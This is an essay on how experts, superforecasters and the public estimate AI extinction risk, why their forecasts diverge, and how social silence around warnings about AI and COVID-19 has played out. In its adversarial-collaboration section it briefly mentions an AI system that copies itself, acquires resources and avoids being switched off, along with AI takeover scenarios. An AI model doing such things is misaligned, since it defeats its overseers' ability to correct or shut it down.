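People who have studied the arguments about AI still disagree widely about the chance that it will cause human extinction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which it paid specialists and skilled forecasters to argue for several months, to see whether they would come to agree, but their views hardly converged. The institute's later work raises doubts about what people mean when they state a small probability of extinction, and its first comparisons of the forecasts with actual events have not shown which side is right.

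### Who took part and how the rounds worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts (Morris 2023, *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*). Superforecasters have a record of unusually accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, mostly on questions settled within two years, such as who would win a foreign election. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, disease, climate change or existential risk in general.

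The economist Ezra Karger designed the tournament with the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Karger described its four stages to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

1. Each participant made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and they revised their forecasts.
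3. The organisers merged teams of superforecasters with teams of experts, and everyone revised again.
4. The merged teams read one another's forecasts and revised a last time.

Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a report by Matt Clancy that uses the results. They had to explain their forecasts, and wrote more than five million words. The institute set money aside to reward accurate short-term forecasts in 2024 and 2030, and paid prizes to participants whose teammates voted their comments the most useful.

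A prize for a correct forecast about 2100 would come too late to motivate people, so the institute also rewarded participants for predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Karger and his colleagues had tested this method on 1,500 members of the public, using questions whose answers would soon be known. Paying people to match superforecasters' answers improved their accuracy about as much as paying them to be right. However, the tournament's main results are participants' own beliefs, which the institute did not reward.

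Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they did not think the risks were serious, so the superforecasters who took part may have been more worried than most. Karger also suspected that some of the most worried experts had stayed away because they were too busy trying to reduce the risks.

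### What the two groups predicted

The table gives median forecasts for 2100. For AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in each field. A catastrophe is the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
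| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% |

Astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth. The experts were no more alarmed than the superforecasters about this danger (last row), so the experts do not simply exaggerate every risk.

The two groups also agreed fairly well about what AI would be able to do. The organisers defined an advanced AI system by a long list of abilities, and the experts expected one in 2046 and the superforecasters in 2060. They disagreed much more about the consequences. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2–3%.

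Estimates varied enormously around the median within each group. Among superforecasters who did not answer zero, the highest estimate of extinction risk from AI was about 100 billion times the lowest. Some participants may also have pictured the wrong event. The questions defined extinction as fewer than about 5,000 survivors, which would require the death of 99.99994% of the population. A commenter on Morris's post suspected that many forecasters had imagined losing 99% or 99.99%, which is much easier to bring about. A 99% loss would leave 80 million survivors, so treating it as extinction would be a form of scope insensitivity that raises estimates of the risk.

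### Months of paid argument

Before any discussion, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.5% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts. By the end, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. The gap in percentage points halved only because the experts' median fell. The superforecasters' median also fell slightly, moving further from the experts' original estimate, and the experts' final median was still about eight times as high as theirs.

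Karger distrusted even this much convergence. Team members had influenced one another, so a statistical test that treats their forecasts as independent overstates the certainty of the result. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

The discussions varied in quality. Karger recalled an expert who based a forecast on Toby Ord's book about existential risk, and a superforecaster who replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. Some exchanges reminded him of two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. One participant wrote in a comment on the announcement that they had spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waited more than a week for a response, by which time they had forgotten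 the details. Another had wanted to set up calls and doubted that comment threads suited such complicated subjects.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest the less flattering explanation that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when they would not soon be embarrassed by the result. As support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were. The difference between the near and distant forecasts may not reflect bias, though, because someone who expects the danger to come from systems that nobody has built yet would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

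The institute also found that the participants who best predicted others' views gave lower estimates of every risk. This is weak evidence that the lower estimates are right, because someone with typical opinions can predict other people's opinions by assuming they agree with her.

### Percentages and odds

The institute also asked several hundred members of the general public online about the same dangers. Their median answers were 5% for extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction from AI, both between the superforecasters' and the experts' figures. The researchers then asked the same people again, this time for odds in the form "1 in X", and showed them eight or ten examples of events with known probabilities, most of them low. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI.

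With 8 billion people alive, the two answers about extinction from any cause imply very different numbers of expected deaths:

5% chance: 0.05 × 8,000,000,000 = 400,000,000

1 in 15 million: 8,000,000,000 ÷ 15,000,000 ≈ 533.

Road accidents kill more than 533 people every day. A government that relied on this survey could justify either an emergency programme or inaction, depending on how the researchers asked the question.

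The odds format may not be the main cause, because the researchers changed the format and added the examples at the same time. People who see a percentage scale may think mainly of numbers between 1 and 99, while people who have just read about one-in-a-million events may think of much smaller ones. In a follow-up, the institute removed the least likely example, and several people chose the lowest number that remained. They may have been unable to tell very small probabilities apart, or they may have wanted to give the lowest answer allowed. Commenters on the announcement proposed testing the two changes separately, by listing rare events as percentages and common ones as odds.

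Examples can also raise estimates. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. When he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000, close to the correct answer of around 1 in 50,000. He also mentioned Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told a journalist that she was an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

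According to Morris, psychologists have long known that people tend to ignore very small probabilities or, when asked to think about one, to exaggerate it. This affects any stated "probability of doom". Someone who has never thought about the question and answers 2% may only mean that extinction is possible but unlikely. She could test whether she believes the number by asking herself if she thinks AI is 6,000 times as likely to end humanity by 2100 as lightning is to kill a particular American.

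It is unclear how far the problem extends to the tournament. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect there because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Both groups also gave figures such as 0.004% without odds to help them. But another commenter pointed out that an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would still matter a lot. In September 2024, Karger said that the institute had not yet repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters.

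That experiment could matter more than the disagreement between the two groups. A 0.38% chance of extinction means about 30 million expected deaths and a 3% chance means 240 million, and either would justify a serious effort to prevent it. A 1 in 30 million chance means 267. The tenfold disagreement does matter for finer decisions. Clancy's report examines whether faster scientific progress is worth the dangers it creates, and the answer depends heavily on which group's forecasts he uses. Karger recommends trying both sets of forecasts and being less confident in any conclusion that changes.

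### Why sceptical and concerned forecasters disagree

Critics complained that participants in the tournament had too many topics to engage seriously with any of them. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute therefore brought together 22 people with strongly opposed views on AI risk to discuss only that topic. The concerned group began with a median estimate of 25% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, began with 0.1%. Participants in both groups spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject. According to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024), the concerned group finished at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%.

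Most people could follow the other side's arguments by the end, so Karger concluded that the disagreement did not come from a failure to listen. He also rejected, with more regret, the explanation that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. If they had, it would soon have become clear who was right. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds, but they expected even the best one to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

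That question was whether an independent evaluator such as METR, which tests the abilities of advanced AI systems, would find that a system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance of happening by 2030, but said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. A war between two major powers would also have made the concerned group much more worried, perhaps because it could speed up military investment in AI.

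Despite their different headline numbers, the groups gave similar answers to some related questions. The sceptics saw a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically important kinds of mental work. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction or another severe decline in population and well-being, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. Much of the dispute is therefore about how soon the danger will arrive. Someone who expects centuries of warning can reasonably be calmer than someone who expects decades, but both have a reason to want the problem solved.

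General beliefs about the world probably explain some of the rest. In the original tournament, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give them for nuclear war and engineered diseases. They may see civilisation as fragile, while others expect governments and companies to react in time. Another possible reason for the pattern is that the dangers are connected, since AI might help someone build a virus. If the cause is a general view of how societies cope with trouble, a better argument about AI is unlikely to change that view.

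### Checking the short-term forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) shows that both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
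|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, we could multiply the probabilities in each column, and all four together would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. They were not independent, since rapid progress in AI would improve all of them, so the experts' real advantage is smaller. It still supports their view of how fast AI would advance. The gold medal surprised both groups most.

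The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends. These rules had an advantage on questions about rare events that did not happen and quantities that change slowly. Each group's median forecasts were considerably more accurate than those of a typical member.

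None of this shows who is right about extinction. Participants' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of the various long-term risks. Karger had expected this, because the people most and least worried about AI had made similar short-term forecasts, so the outcomes could not strongly favor one group over the other. The questions were also about how capable AI would become, while the two groups mainly disagreed about whether capable systems would be dangerous.

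The results are still relevant. If a sceptic's low estimate for 2100 depends on AI developing slowly, faster progress should raise it, even if that progress is no evidence about whether anyone can control the systems. The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

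### Predictable updating

In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, published in May 2023 shortly after the release of GPT-4, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote that many people who had not worried about existential risk become much more worried after trying a new AI system. This makes sense if they had not expected AI to improve so quickly. But someone who already expects the next system to alarm her should be more alarmed now.

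The argument follows from a rule of probability. A person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. Suppose she gives a 5% chance of extinction from AI. She thinks there is a 60% chance that by 2030 AI will be running laboratories and companies, and she knows that this would frighten her into saying 20%. Otherwise progress will have stalled and she will say 1%. Her expected future estimate is

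0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 1% = 12.4%.

Her 5% is inconsistent with her own expectations. She could raise it to 12.4%, but the rule also allows her to lower her estimate of the chance that AI will run companies, or to decide that 20% would be an overreaction. If she thinks she would be panicking in 2030 rather than reasoning, her opinion then is a poor guide to what she should believe today.

The rule also allows a person to know which way her estimate will probably move. Suppose she says 10% today, and expects a 90% chance of falling to 5% and a 10% chance of rising to 55%. The average is 4.5% + 5.5% = 10%, so she is consistent even though she will probably become less worried. The sceptics in the follow-up study could also be consistent. A 1% chance of moving to 1% contributes 0.01 percentage points to their 0.1% estimate, so it should fall slightly, to about 0.09%, if no evaluator reports that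 AI can copy itself and avoid being switched off.

Satisfying the rule does not show that an estimate is correct, since someone who says one in a billion and expects never to change her mind satisfies it perfectly. The rule is most useful to people whose opinions keep moving in the same direction. Being surprised by AI once is not embarrassing, but a forecaster who is surprised by it every year should suspect that she is still expecting too little. Carlsmith raised his own estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 from about 5% in 2021 to above 10% a year later.

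### AI researchers' estimates and the warnings of 2026

Katja Grace and colleagues conducted a much larger survey of AI researchers in late 2023, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They invited people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied, about 15%. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Unlike the tournament, the survey started from a clearly defined population, but respondents didn't have to discuss or defend their answers.

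The survey's wording also affected its results. Researchers who were asked specifically about the same outcome resulting from people losing control of advanced AI gave a median of 10%, higher than the median for AI overall. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. The difference is much smaller than the public's, but it suggests that a question's wording affects even people with technical knowledge.

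Some statements from 2026 are more alarming. In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade, though he judged current models low-risk (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #81*, September 2026). In November, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, November 2026).

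| Who and when | Event | Period | Estimate | How they gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 0.38% | Tournament with four months of discussion |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 3% | The same tournament |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent loss of power | No deadline | 5% | Survey without discussion |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Extinction | Within a decade | Above 10% | Personal estimate |
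| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | Within three years | "High risk", no number | Remark at a public lecture |

These figures do not form a trend, because they describe different events over different periods. A takeover might leave most people alive, and "high risk" could mean almost any number, as Khan's optimistic 15% shows. The two statements also come from people who have spent years on AI safety, and those who consider the danger negligible rarely choose that career.

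The difference between Hubinger and the tournament's AI experts is larger than it looks because their forecasts cover different periods. If the risk were the same every year, 10% within a decade would mean about 1% a year, while 3% between 2022 and 2100 would mean about 0.04%. Four years of unexpectedly rapid progress may explain some of the difference, and the choice of Hubinger for the comparison certainly explains some. To separate the two effects, someone would have to ask the 2022 participants the same questions again. The institute wrote in 2023 that it wanted to ask them how the short-term results had changed their long-term forecasts.

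## Waiting for others to react: the smoke-filled room, AI and COVID-19

Someone who privately thinks AI could well cause human extinction may still do nothing if nobody around her seems worried. Writers on existential risk often explain this with a 1968 experiment in which students stayed at their desks while smoke filled the room. Yudkowsky used it in 2017 to argue that no event will make it socially safe to worry about AI, and other rationalists applied it to COVID-19 in February 2020.

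### The smoke-filled room

In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire, then piped artificial smoke into the room through a vent. Some students were alone, some sat in groups of three in which nobody knew the smoke was staged, and others sat with two actors told to ignore it. Yudkowsky's *Bystander Apathy*, which covers the same material as a section of his 2008 chapter, gives the results.

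| Who was in the room | How often anyone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student | 75% |
| Three students | 38% |
| One student and two calm actors | 10% |

If each student in a group of three had a 75% chance of reporting the smoke whatever the others did, at least one would have reported it in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). In the experiment, someone reported it in only three of the eight groups. With so few groups, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 76%, but even 76% is well below 98%.

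Latané and Darley thought people treat other people's calm as information. Students who stayed in the room said afterwards that they had decided there was no fire. Many took the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested it was a "truth gas" to make them answer the questionnaire honestly.

Relying on other people in this way can be sensible. Suppose a student thinks there is a 50% chance of a fire, and that anyone would react to a fire 75% of the time but never to steam. If two others stay calm, her odds of a fire should fall by a factor of 4 × 4 = 16, to a probability of about 6%. But this assumes that each of them judged the smoke independently. If they are both waiting for someone else to react, their calm is not evidence, and three people can reassure one another even though none of them knows whether there is a fire.

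Another explanation is fear of looking foolish. People don't want to panic over what might only be steam, so they try to look calm while glancing at others who are doing the same. Psychologists call the result pluralistic ignorance.

An earlier experiment by the same psychologists suggests that neither explanation is complete. Participants heard someone in another room having what sounded like an epileptic seizure. Those who believed they were the only witness were much more likely to help than those who thought other people were listening, and on average they did so in less than a third of the time. The witnesses could not see one another, so they could not observe anyone's calm or embarrass themselves. They may have assumed that someone else would help, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

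Crowds do not always make people passive. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) examined security-camera footage of public conflicts in three countries and found that someone was more likely to intervene when more bystanders were present. This is compatible with the smoke-filled room experiment, because each bystander could still have been less likely to step in than if she had been alone. A fight is also easier to recognise as an emergency than smoke from a vent or most warnings about AI.

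### Yudkowsky's fire alarm argument

In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky observed that people leave when they hear a fire alarm but hesitate when they see smoke coming from under a door. He considered the alarm weaker evidence of fire, because he could not remember one that had turned out to mean a fire. He concluded that an alarm works by creating common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by leaving.

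If people hesitated over smoke because they doubted there was a fire, they would hesitate even more over an alarm. Yudkowsky therefore thought they mistake fear of embarrassment for uncertainty about the danger.

In 2017 many AI researchers said that artificial general intelligence was too far off for useful work on its dangers, which could begin when it was closer. Yudkowsky replied that they would never get a clear signal to start. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. People who do not yet know how to build something feel much the same whether it is fifty years away or two, and those outside the leading project know even less.

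Yudkowsky once asked a panel of eminent AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other was confident that no program would score 80–90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best score at the time was 50–60%. A few months later a program reached about 70%, so the prediction still held. Yudkowsky thought the silence showed that the panel's confidence about the next few decades did not come from any detailed model of progress.

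He expected every sign to be open to dispute. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mainly learned that chess was easier to program than they had assumed. He thought the victory of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo at the board game Go had revealed more about general methods, but admitted that nobody knew whether it meant artificial general intelligence was ten years away.

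The essay includes a test for people who say they are too uncertain to act. They imagine that everyone shares their estimate of when the technology will probably arrive and considers it right to act on that estimate. If acting would then feel much easier, uncertainty about the date was not what had stopped them.

Yudkowsky also doubted that people who postpone a task will do it later. When his institute was short of money, he noticed that people who planned to donate "next year" were often still planning to a year later. He advised anyone who intended to eventually work on AI safety to spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best plan they could, and to publish it even if it was inadequate.

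### Grace's reply

In *Beyond fire alarms*, Katja Grace (2021) agreed with about half of this, but argued that real alarms don't work as Yudkowsky described. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed even though an alarm was also ringing. The psychologist in the film told her that the participants were genuine, although his team never published the results. A 1979 fire at a Woolworths shop in Manchester killed ten people, all in the restaurant. An evacuation expert said that customers who had paid for their meals could hear the alarms and see the smoke, but thought they had time to finish eating.

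Grace thought that alarms help for more ordinary reasons. They wake people and make an unbearable noise. In a school or dormitory, they also mean that someone in authority will be angry with anyone who stays. Finally, an alarm gives a cautious person a reason to look for a fire that does not depend on her own judgement. Her friends may not trust her sense of smell, but they will not laugh at her for responding to an alarm.

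Societies have also become worried about dangers without a single decisive event. Concern about the ozone layer began with a few scientists and spread as evidence accumulated. So did concern about experiments that combine DNA from different organisms, although some scientists objected until the end. Grace expected concern about AI to spread in the same way, with people trading slightly more worried remarks, a few risking their reputations, and others then finding it easier to join them. She did not think this process worked well and suspected it would be too slow for AI.

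She also argued that although groups reacted less than individuals, the experiment does not show which of them was wrong, since the smoke was harmless. People who live in groups may have learned to rely on others because a person alone is too easily frightened. In an informal poll of her Twitter followers, a sizable minority said they felt pressure to take precautions more often than pressure not to.

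Grace also doubted that the problem was specific to fear. She expected to find it almost as hard to leave a room of people filling in questionnaires if hundred-dollar bills were falling outside the window. Getting up may be awkward because it implies that the others should follow, and it is painful if nobody does. To test these explanations, she suggested comparing leaving without a word to leaving after saying "I'm just going to go outside because I'm an unreasonably cautious person", which admits fear but does not ask anyone to follow. If people find the second easier, fear of seeming frightened cannot be the main obstacle. Nobody appears to have run this experiment.

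If Grace is right, many things besides an alarm can break a silence:

- One person can go first, and others can respond to her worries without laughing.
- People can discuss a danger in pairs before they discuss it in front of a large group.
- Survey results give worried people something to cite, such as the median AI researcher's 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.
- An institution can write a cautious rule long before an emergency, when the rule does not make anyone look frightened.
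- A company can give someone the authority to halt a project, as a fire warden can clear a building.

She also suggested creating an alarm for AI by choosing measurable thresholds in advance and getting respected people to agree on what should happen when a system crosses one. Her advice to individuals was milder than Yudkowsky's. They should assume that other people's calm has influenced them and adjust for it, but they shouldn't treat the absence of an alarm as a reason to act as though the building were already on fire.

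### COVID-19 in early 2020

COVID-19 tested these ideas on a danger that would either arrive within weeks or fade. On 27 February 2020, Jacob Falkovich compared the public to the students in the smoke-filled room in *Seeing the Smoke*, an essay on his blog Putanumonit. He thought that most people needed social approval before they would prepare for a pandemic that was already in the news, so he gave his readers permission. He advised them to buy food, soap and medicine, and to decide in advance what would make them stay at home. He estimated that a month's dry food and disinfectant wipes would cost $100.

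Falkovich was especially annoyed by journalists who compared the virus with seasonal flu. Cases outside China were doubling about every five days. At that rate they would double six times in a month, a 64-fold increase, so the number of deaths so far was a poor guide to the eventual toll.

The table sets what rationalists and effective altruists were doing against events elsewhere.

| Date in 2020 | Rationalists and effective altruists | Officials, press and markets |
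|---|---|---|
| Late January | Some discuss estimates of how fast the virus spreads | The World Health Organization declares a global emergency |
| Early February | Some in Silicon Valley stock up and cancel large gatherings | The New York Times reports that the virus looks "increasingly like a pandemic" |
| 13 February | | Vox publishes an article that Falkovich says mocks Silicon Valley's fears |
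| 17–19 February | Yudkowsky asks how markets should react, and Falkovich decides to sell a tenth of his shares | The S&P 500 index of American shares closes at a record high |
| 25–28 February | Falkovich publishes his essay, and LessWrong opens a thread for practical advice | An American health official says the virus will spread in the country, and share prices fall sharply |
| 2–6 March | Scott Alexander suggests storing food, and effective altruists postpone their events in the San Francisco Bay Area | |
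| 11–16 March | | The World Health Organization calls the outbreak a pandemic, and Bay Area counties order residents to stay at home |

Falkovich had long believed that share prices reflect what the public knows, and most people who answered Yudkowsky's question trusted the market over their own judgement. The index then fell by about 34% in less than five weeks. Falkovich's timing was excellent, but he had sold only a tenth of his shares. Even if he had bought them back on the worst day, he would have saved only about 3.4% of the total value of his shares.

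His essay did affect some readers. One in Australia had assumed there was no need to worry while investors were calm, but after reading it bought supplies, and later took a child out of school before the schools closed.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote *On "armchair epidemiology"* (2020) as an apology for not adequately warning a friend about COVID-19. She had emailed him about the virus on 4 February, but he was afraid of ridicule. By the end of March, both of her parents had the disease. Aaronson knew that fear of other people's reactions had influenced him, whereas the students in the smoke-filled room claimed that they had barely noticed one another.

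### How early the rationalists were

Falkovich called COVID-19 the best test since Bitcoin of whether rationalists could do much better than common sense, and he credited rationality with teaching people to react to smoke. In a later LessWrong review, the user DirectedEvolution checked this by searching the New York Times for articles about the virus. The newspaper published 85 in the first week of February and 108 in the five days before Falkovich's essay. By then it was reporting that the virus had reached American communities and that schools might close. The reviewer compared the essay to "seeing the fire and choking on the smoke" and concluded that it roughly matched the newspaper's coverage.

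The reviewer looked at only one newspaper, and did so with hindsight. The two articles from the first week that now seem most important made up about 2% of that week's coverage, and a reader at the time could easily have missed them. The essay also told people what to do, while many of the articles only reported what was happening. The reviewer thought the essay's main value was as a message to other members of the community.

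Bloggers elsewhere were at least as alarmed. On 5 February, The Automatic Earth (2020) quoted a British researcher's late-January forecast that more than 250,000 people in Wuhan would be infected by 4 February. Telenko (2020), in *COVID-19 Update, Morning 2-21-2020*, called the outbreak a "Biological Chernobyl" six days before Falkovich's essay. Warnings from unfashionable sources can make a danger easier to dismiss. One of Falkovich's readers had taken the virus less seriously because far-right websites kept writing about it.

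Some of the community's best-known writers were cautious. In Slate Star Codex's *Coronavirus* (2020), posted on 2 March, Alexander asked readers not to let his advice overrule "what government agencies or your common sense are telling you". He recommended storing food but not water or a generator, because Wuhan had kept its water and electricity.

Alexander returned to the subject that April in *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*. He criticised news organisations for mocking people who gave warnings, and cited a Vox tweet that asked whether this would be a deadly pandemic and answered "No." But he did not think they should have known what was coming. On 20 February superforecasters had given only a 3% chance that there would be more than 200,000 cases a month later, and the count did pass that number. He thought officials and journalists had failed to make sensible decisions under uncertainty,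 since even a 10% chance of a pandemic was a good reason to prepare.

By this standard, Falkovich's readers did not need to predict anything. On 28 February a commenter on LessWrong cited a forecast on the site Metaculus of a 19% chance that the virus would infect billions of people, and called the moment "partly a test run" for an existential risk. Another reader told Falkovich that basic preparation was obviously correct, and that he would very probably look foolish in six months for recommending it. Both claims could be true, so fear of looking foolish is a poor guide to whether to prepare for an unlikely disaster.

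One reader doubted that rationality had taught anyone a special skill, since the calculations required only school mathematics. The reader pointed to the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people often agreed with a group's obviously wrong answer but usually stopped once one other person dissented. Rationalists who worried about the virus had friends who worried too, so they did not feel weird. This explanation fits the smoke experiment better than Falkovich's. It also implies that the community could just as easily reassure its members about a danger that their friends ignore.

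COVID-19 is only one case, and people chose to write about it because the warnings had come true. To judge whether rationalists are good at noticing danger, someone would also have to count the times they prepared for disasters that never happened.

### From the 2023 statement to the official warnings of 2026

Early in 2023 the White House press secretary laughed at a question about AI killing everyone. That May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement to try to end the embarrassment of raising the subject. According to its preamble, the statement was meant to "create common knowledge" of the growing number of experts who took the most severe risks seriously. The organisers published the names together so that no signatory had to speak out alone, and they kept the statement short enough that people who disagreed about timelines and policies could still sign it.

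Grace had argued two years earlier that an endorsement of this kind is closer to a fire alarm than any technical advance is. When Stephen Hawking said AI was dangerous, he took responsibility for the judgement, and other people could cite him. After AlphaGo's victory, everyone had to decide for themselves what it meant.

Nobody can measure how much difference the statement made. Many people were already thinking about AI, since ChatGPT had come out six months earlier and GPT-4 in March. Open mockery also continued, and in June the journal *Nature* published the editorial that dismissed talk of extinction as "fearmongering".

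By late 2026, however, concern had reached institutions that few people would call eccentric. On 23 November António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (November 2026), published in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026).

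Members of the US Congress have gone further and drafted laws. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals that would each set up a regulator and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have also introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (December 2026) reports that Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech early that month.

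Yudkowsky's prediction has therefore had mixed success. He expected the heads of prestigious AI groups to keep dismissing talk of extinction until the end, but the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the 2023 statement. He also imagined sceptics still saying that no AI could hold a sensible conversation, a claim they can no longer make. But no single event has produced agreement about how close the danger is. Concern spread gradually, through better systems and more respectable endorsements, much as Grace expected.

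The public silence among experts and governments has largely ended, and a politician who wants to raise the subject no longer has to go first. Binding action has been much slower. Guterres can urge countries to agree but cannot make them, and an essay in a party journal has no legal force. None of the American bills had passed by 4 December 2026, and most of the measures in one would take 18 months to start.

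If embarrassment had been the only obstacle, governments would probably have acted faster once it faded. Some officials still consider extinction very unlikely. Governments also have a reason to wait for one another, even when everyone recognizes the danger. A student in the smoke experiment could have escaped a fire by leaving alone, but a country that stops building advanced AI is still exposed to systems that other countries build.

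## Whether to soften strange claims or state them bluntly

People who warn others about extinction have to decide whether to soften claims that sound strange. A much-discussed 2014 post advised effective altruists to voice fewer of their odd opinions so that listeners would take the important ones seriously. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares took nearly the opposite approach and called their book about AI *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Researchers have since measured how people react to such warnings, but nobody seems to have compared reactions to blunt and softened versions of the same argument.

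### A budget for strange opinions

In his 2014 post *You have a set amount of "weirdness points". Spend them wisely*, Peter Wildeford worried that effective altruists held too many weird ideas at once. Some of them wanted people to give away half their income, become vegan, support open borders, arrange to have their bodies frozen after death and pay for research on AI safety. Wildeford didn't object to weirdness itself, since democracy and the abolition of slavery were once weird ideas too.

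Wildeford expected each of these ideas to make the others less persuasive. People doubt claims that sound absurd or that few others believe, and they let one odd trait colour their opinion of the whole person, which psychologists call the halo effect. He hoped to use this effect in reverse, because someone who seems normal in most ways can make a single strange belief seem more normal. His advice followed from treating weirdness as a currency in short supply:

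- Push one strange idea, and choose the one that would do the most good.
- Dress conventionally, because a punk rocker who promotes veganism is also spending points on her clothes.
- Support a familiar policy if it is almost as good. Instead of a universal basic income, one could promote tax credits for low earners and looser zoning laws.
- Begin with a small request and build up, or begin with a large one and settle for less.

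He also suggested that different organizations in the movement handle different causes. For example, 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, might say little about AI and leave the subject to Yudkowsky's institute.

Wildeford did not think the evidence for this was "all that strong". He said he was sceptical, offered it as a hypothesis that pushing a single idea helps, and asked for market research on how weird outsiders found each belief.

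Whether one idea is the right number depends on how many listeners each additional idea drives away. Suppose that anyone still listening has a 10% chance of adopting each idea she hears, and that a speaker keeps a fraction r of her audience with each idea after the first. Listeners who leave adopt nothing. If she voices n ideas, the average listener adopts

0.1 × n × r^(n − 1) ideas.

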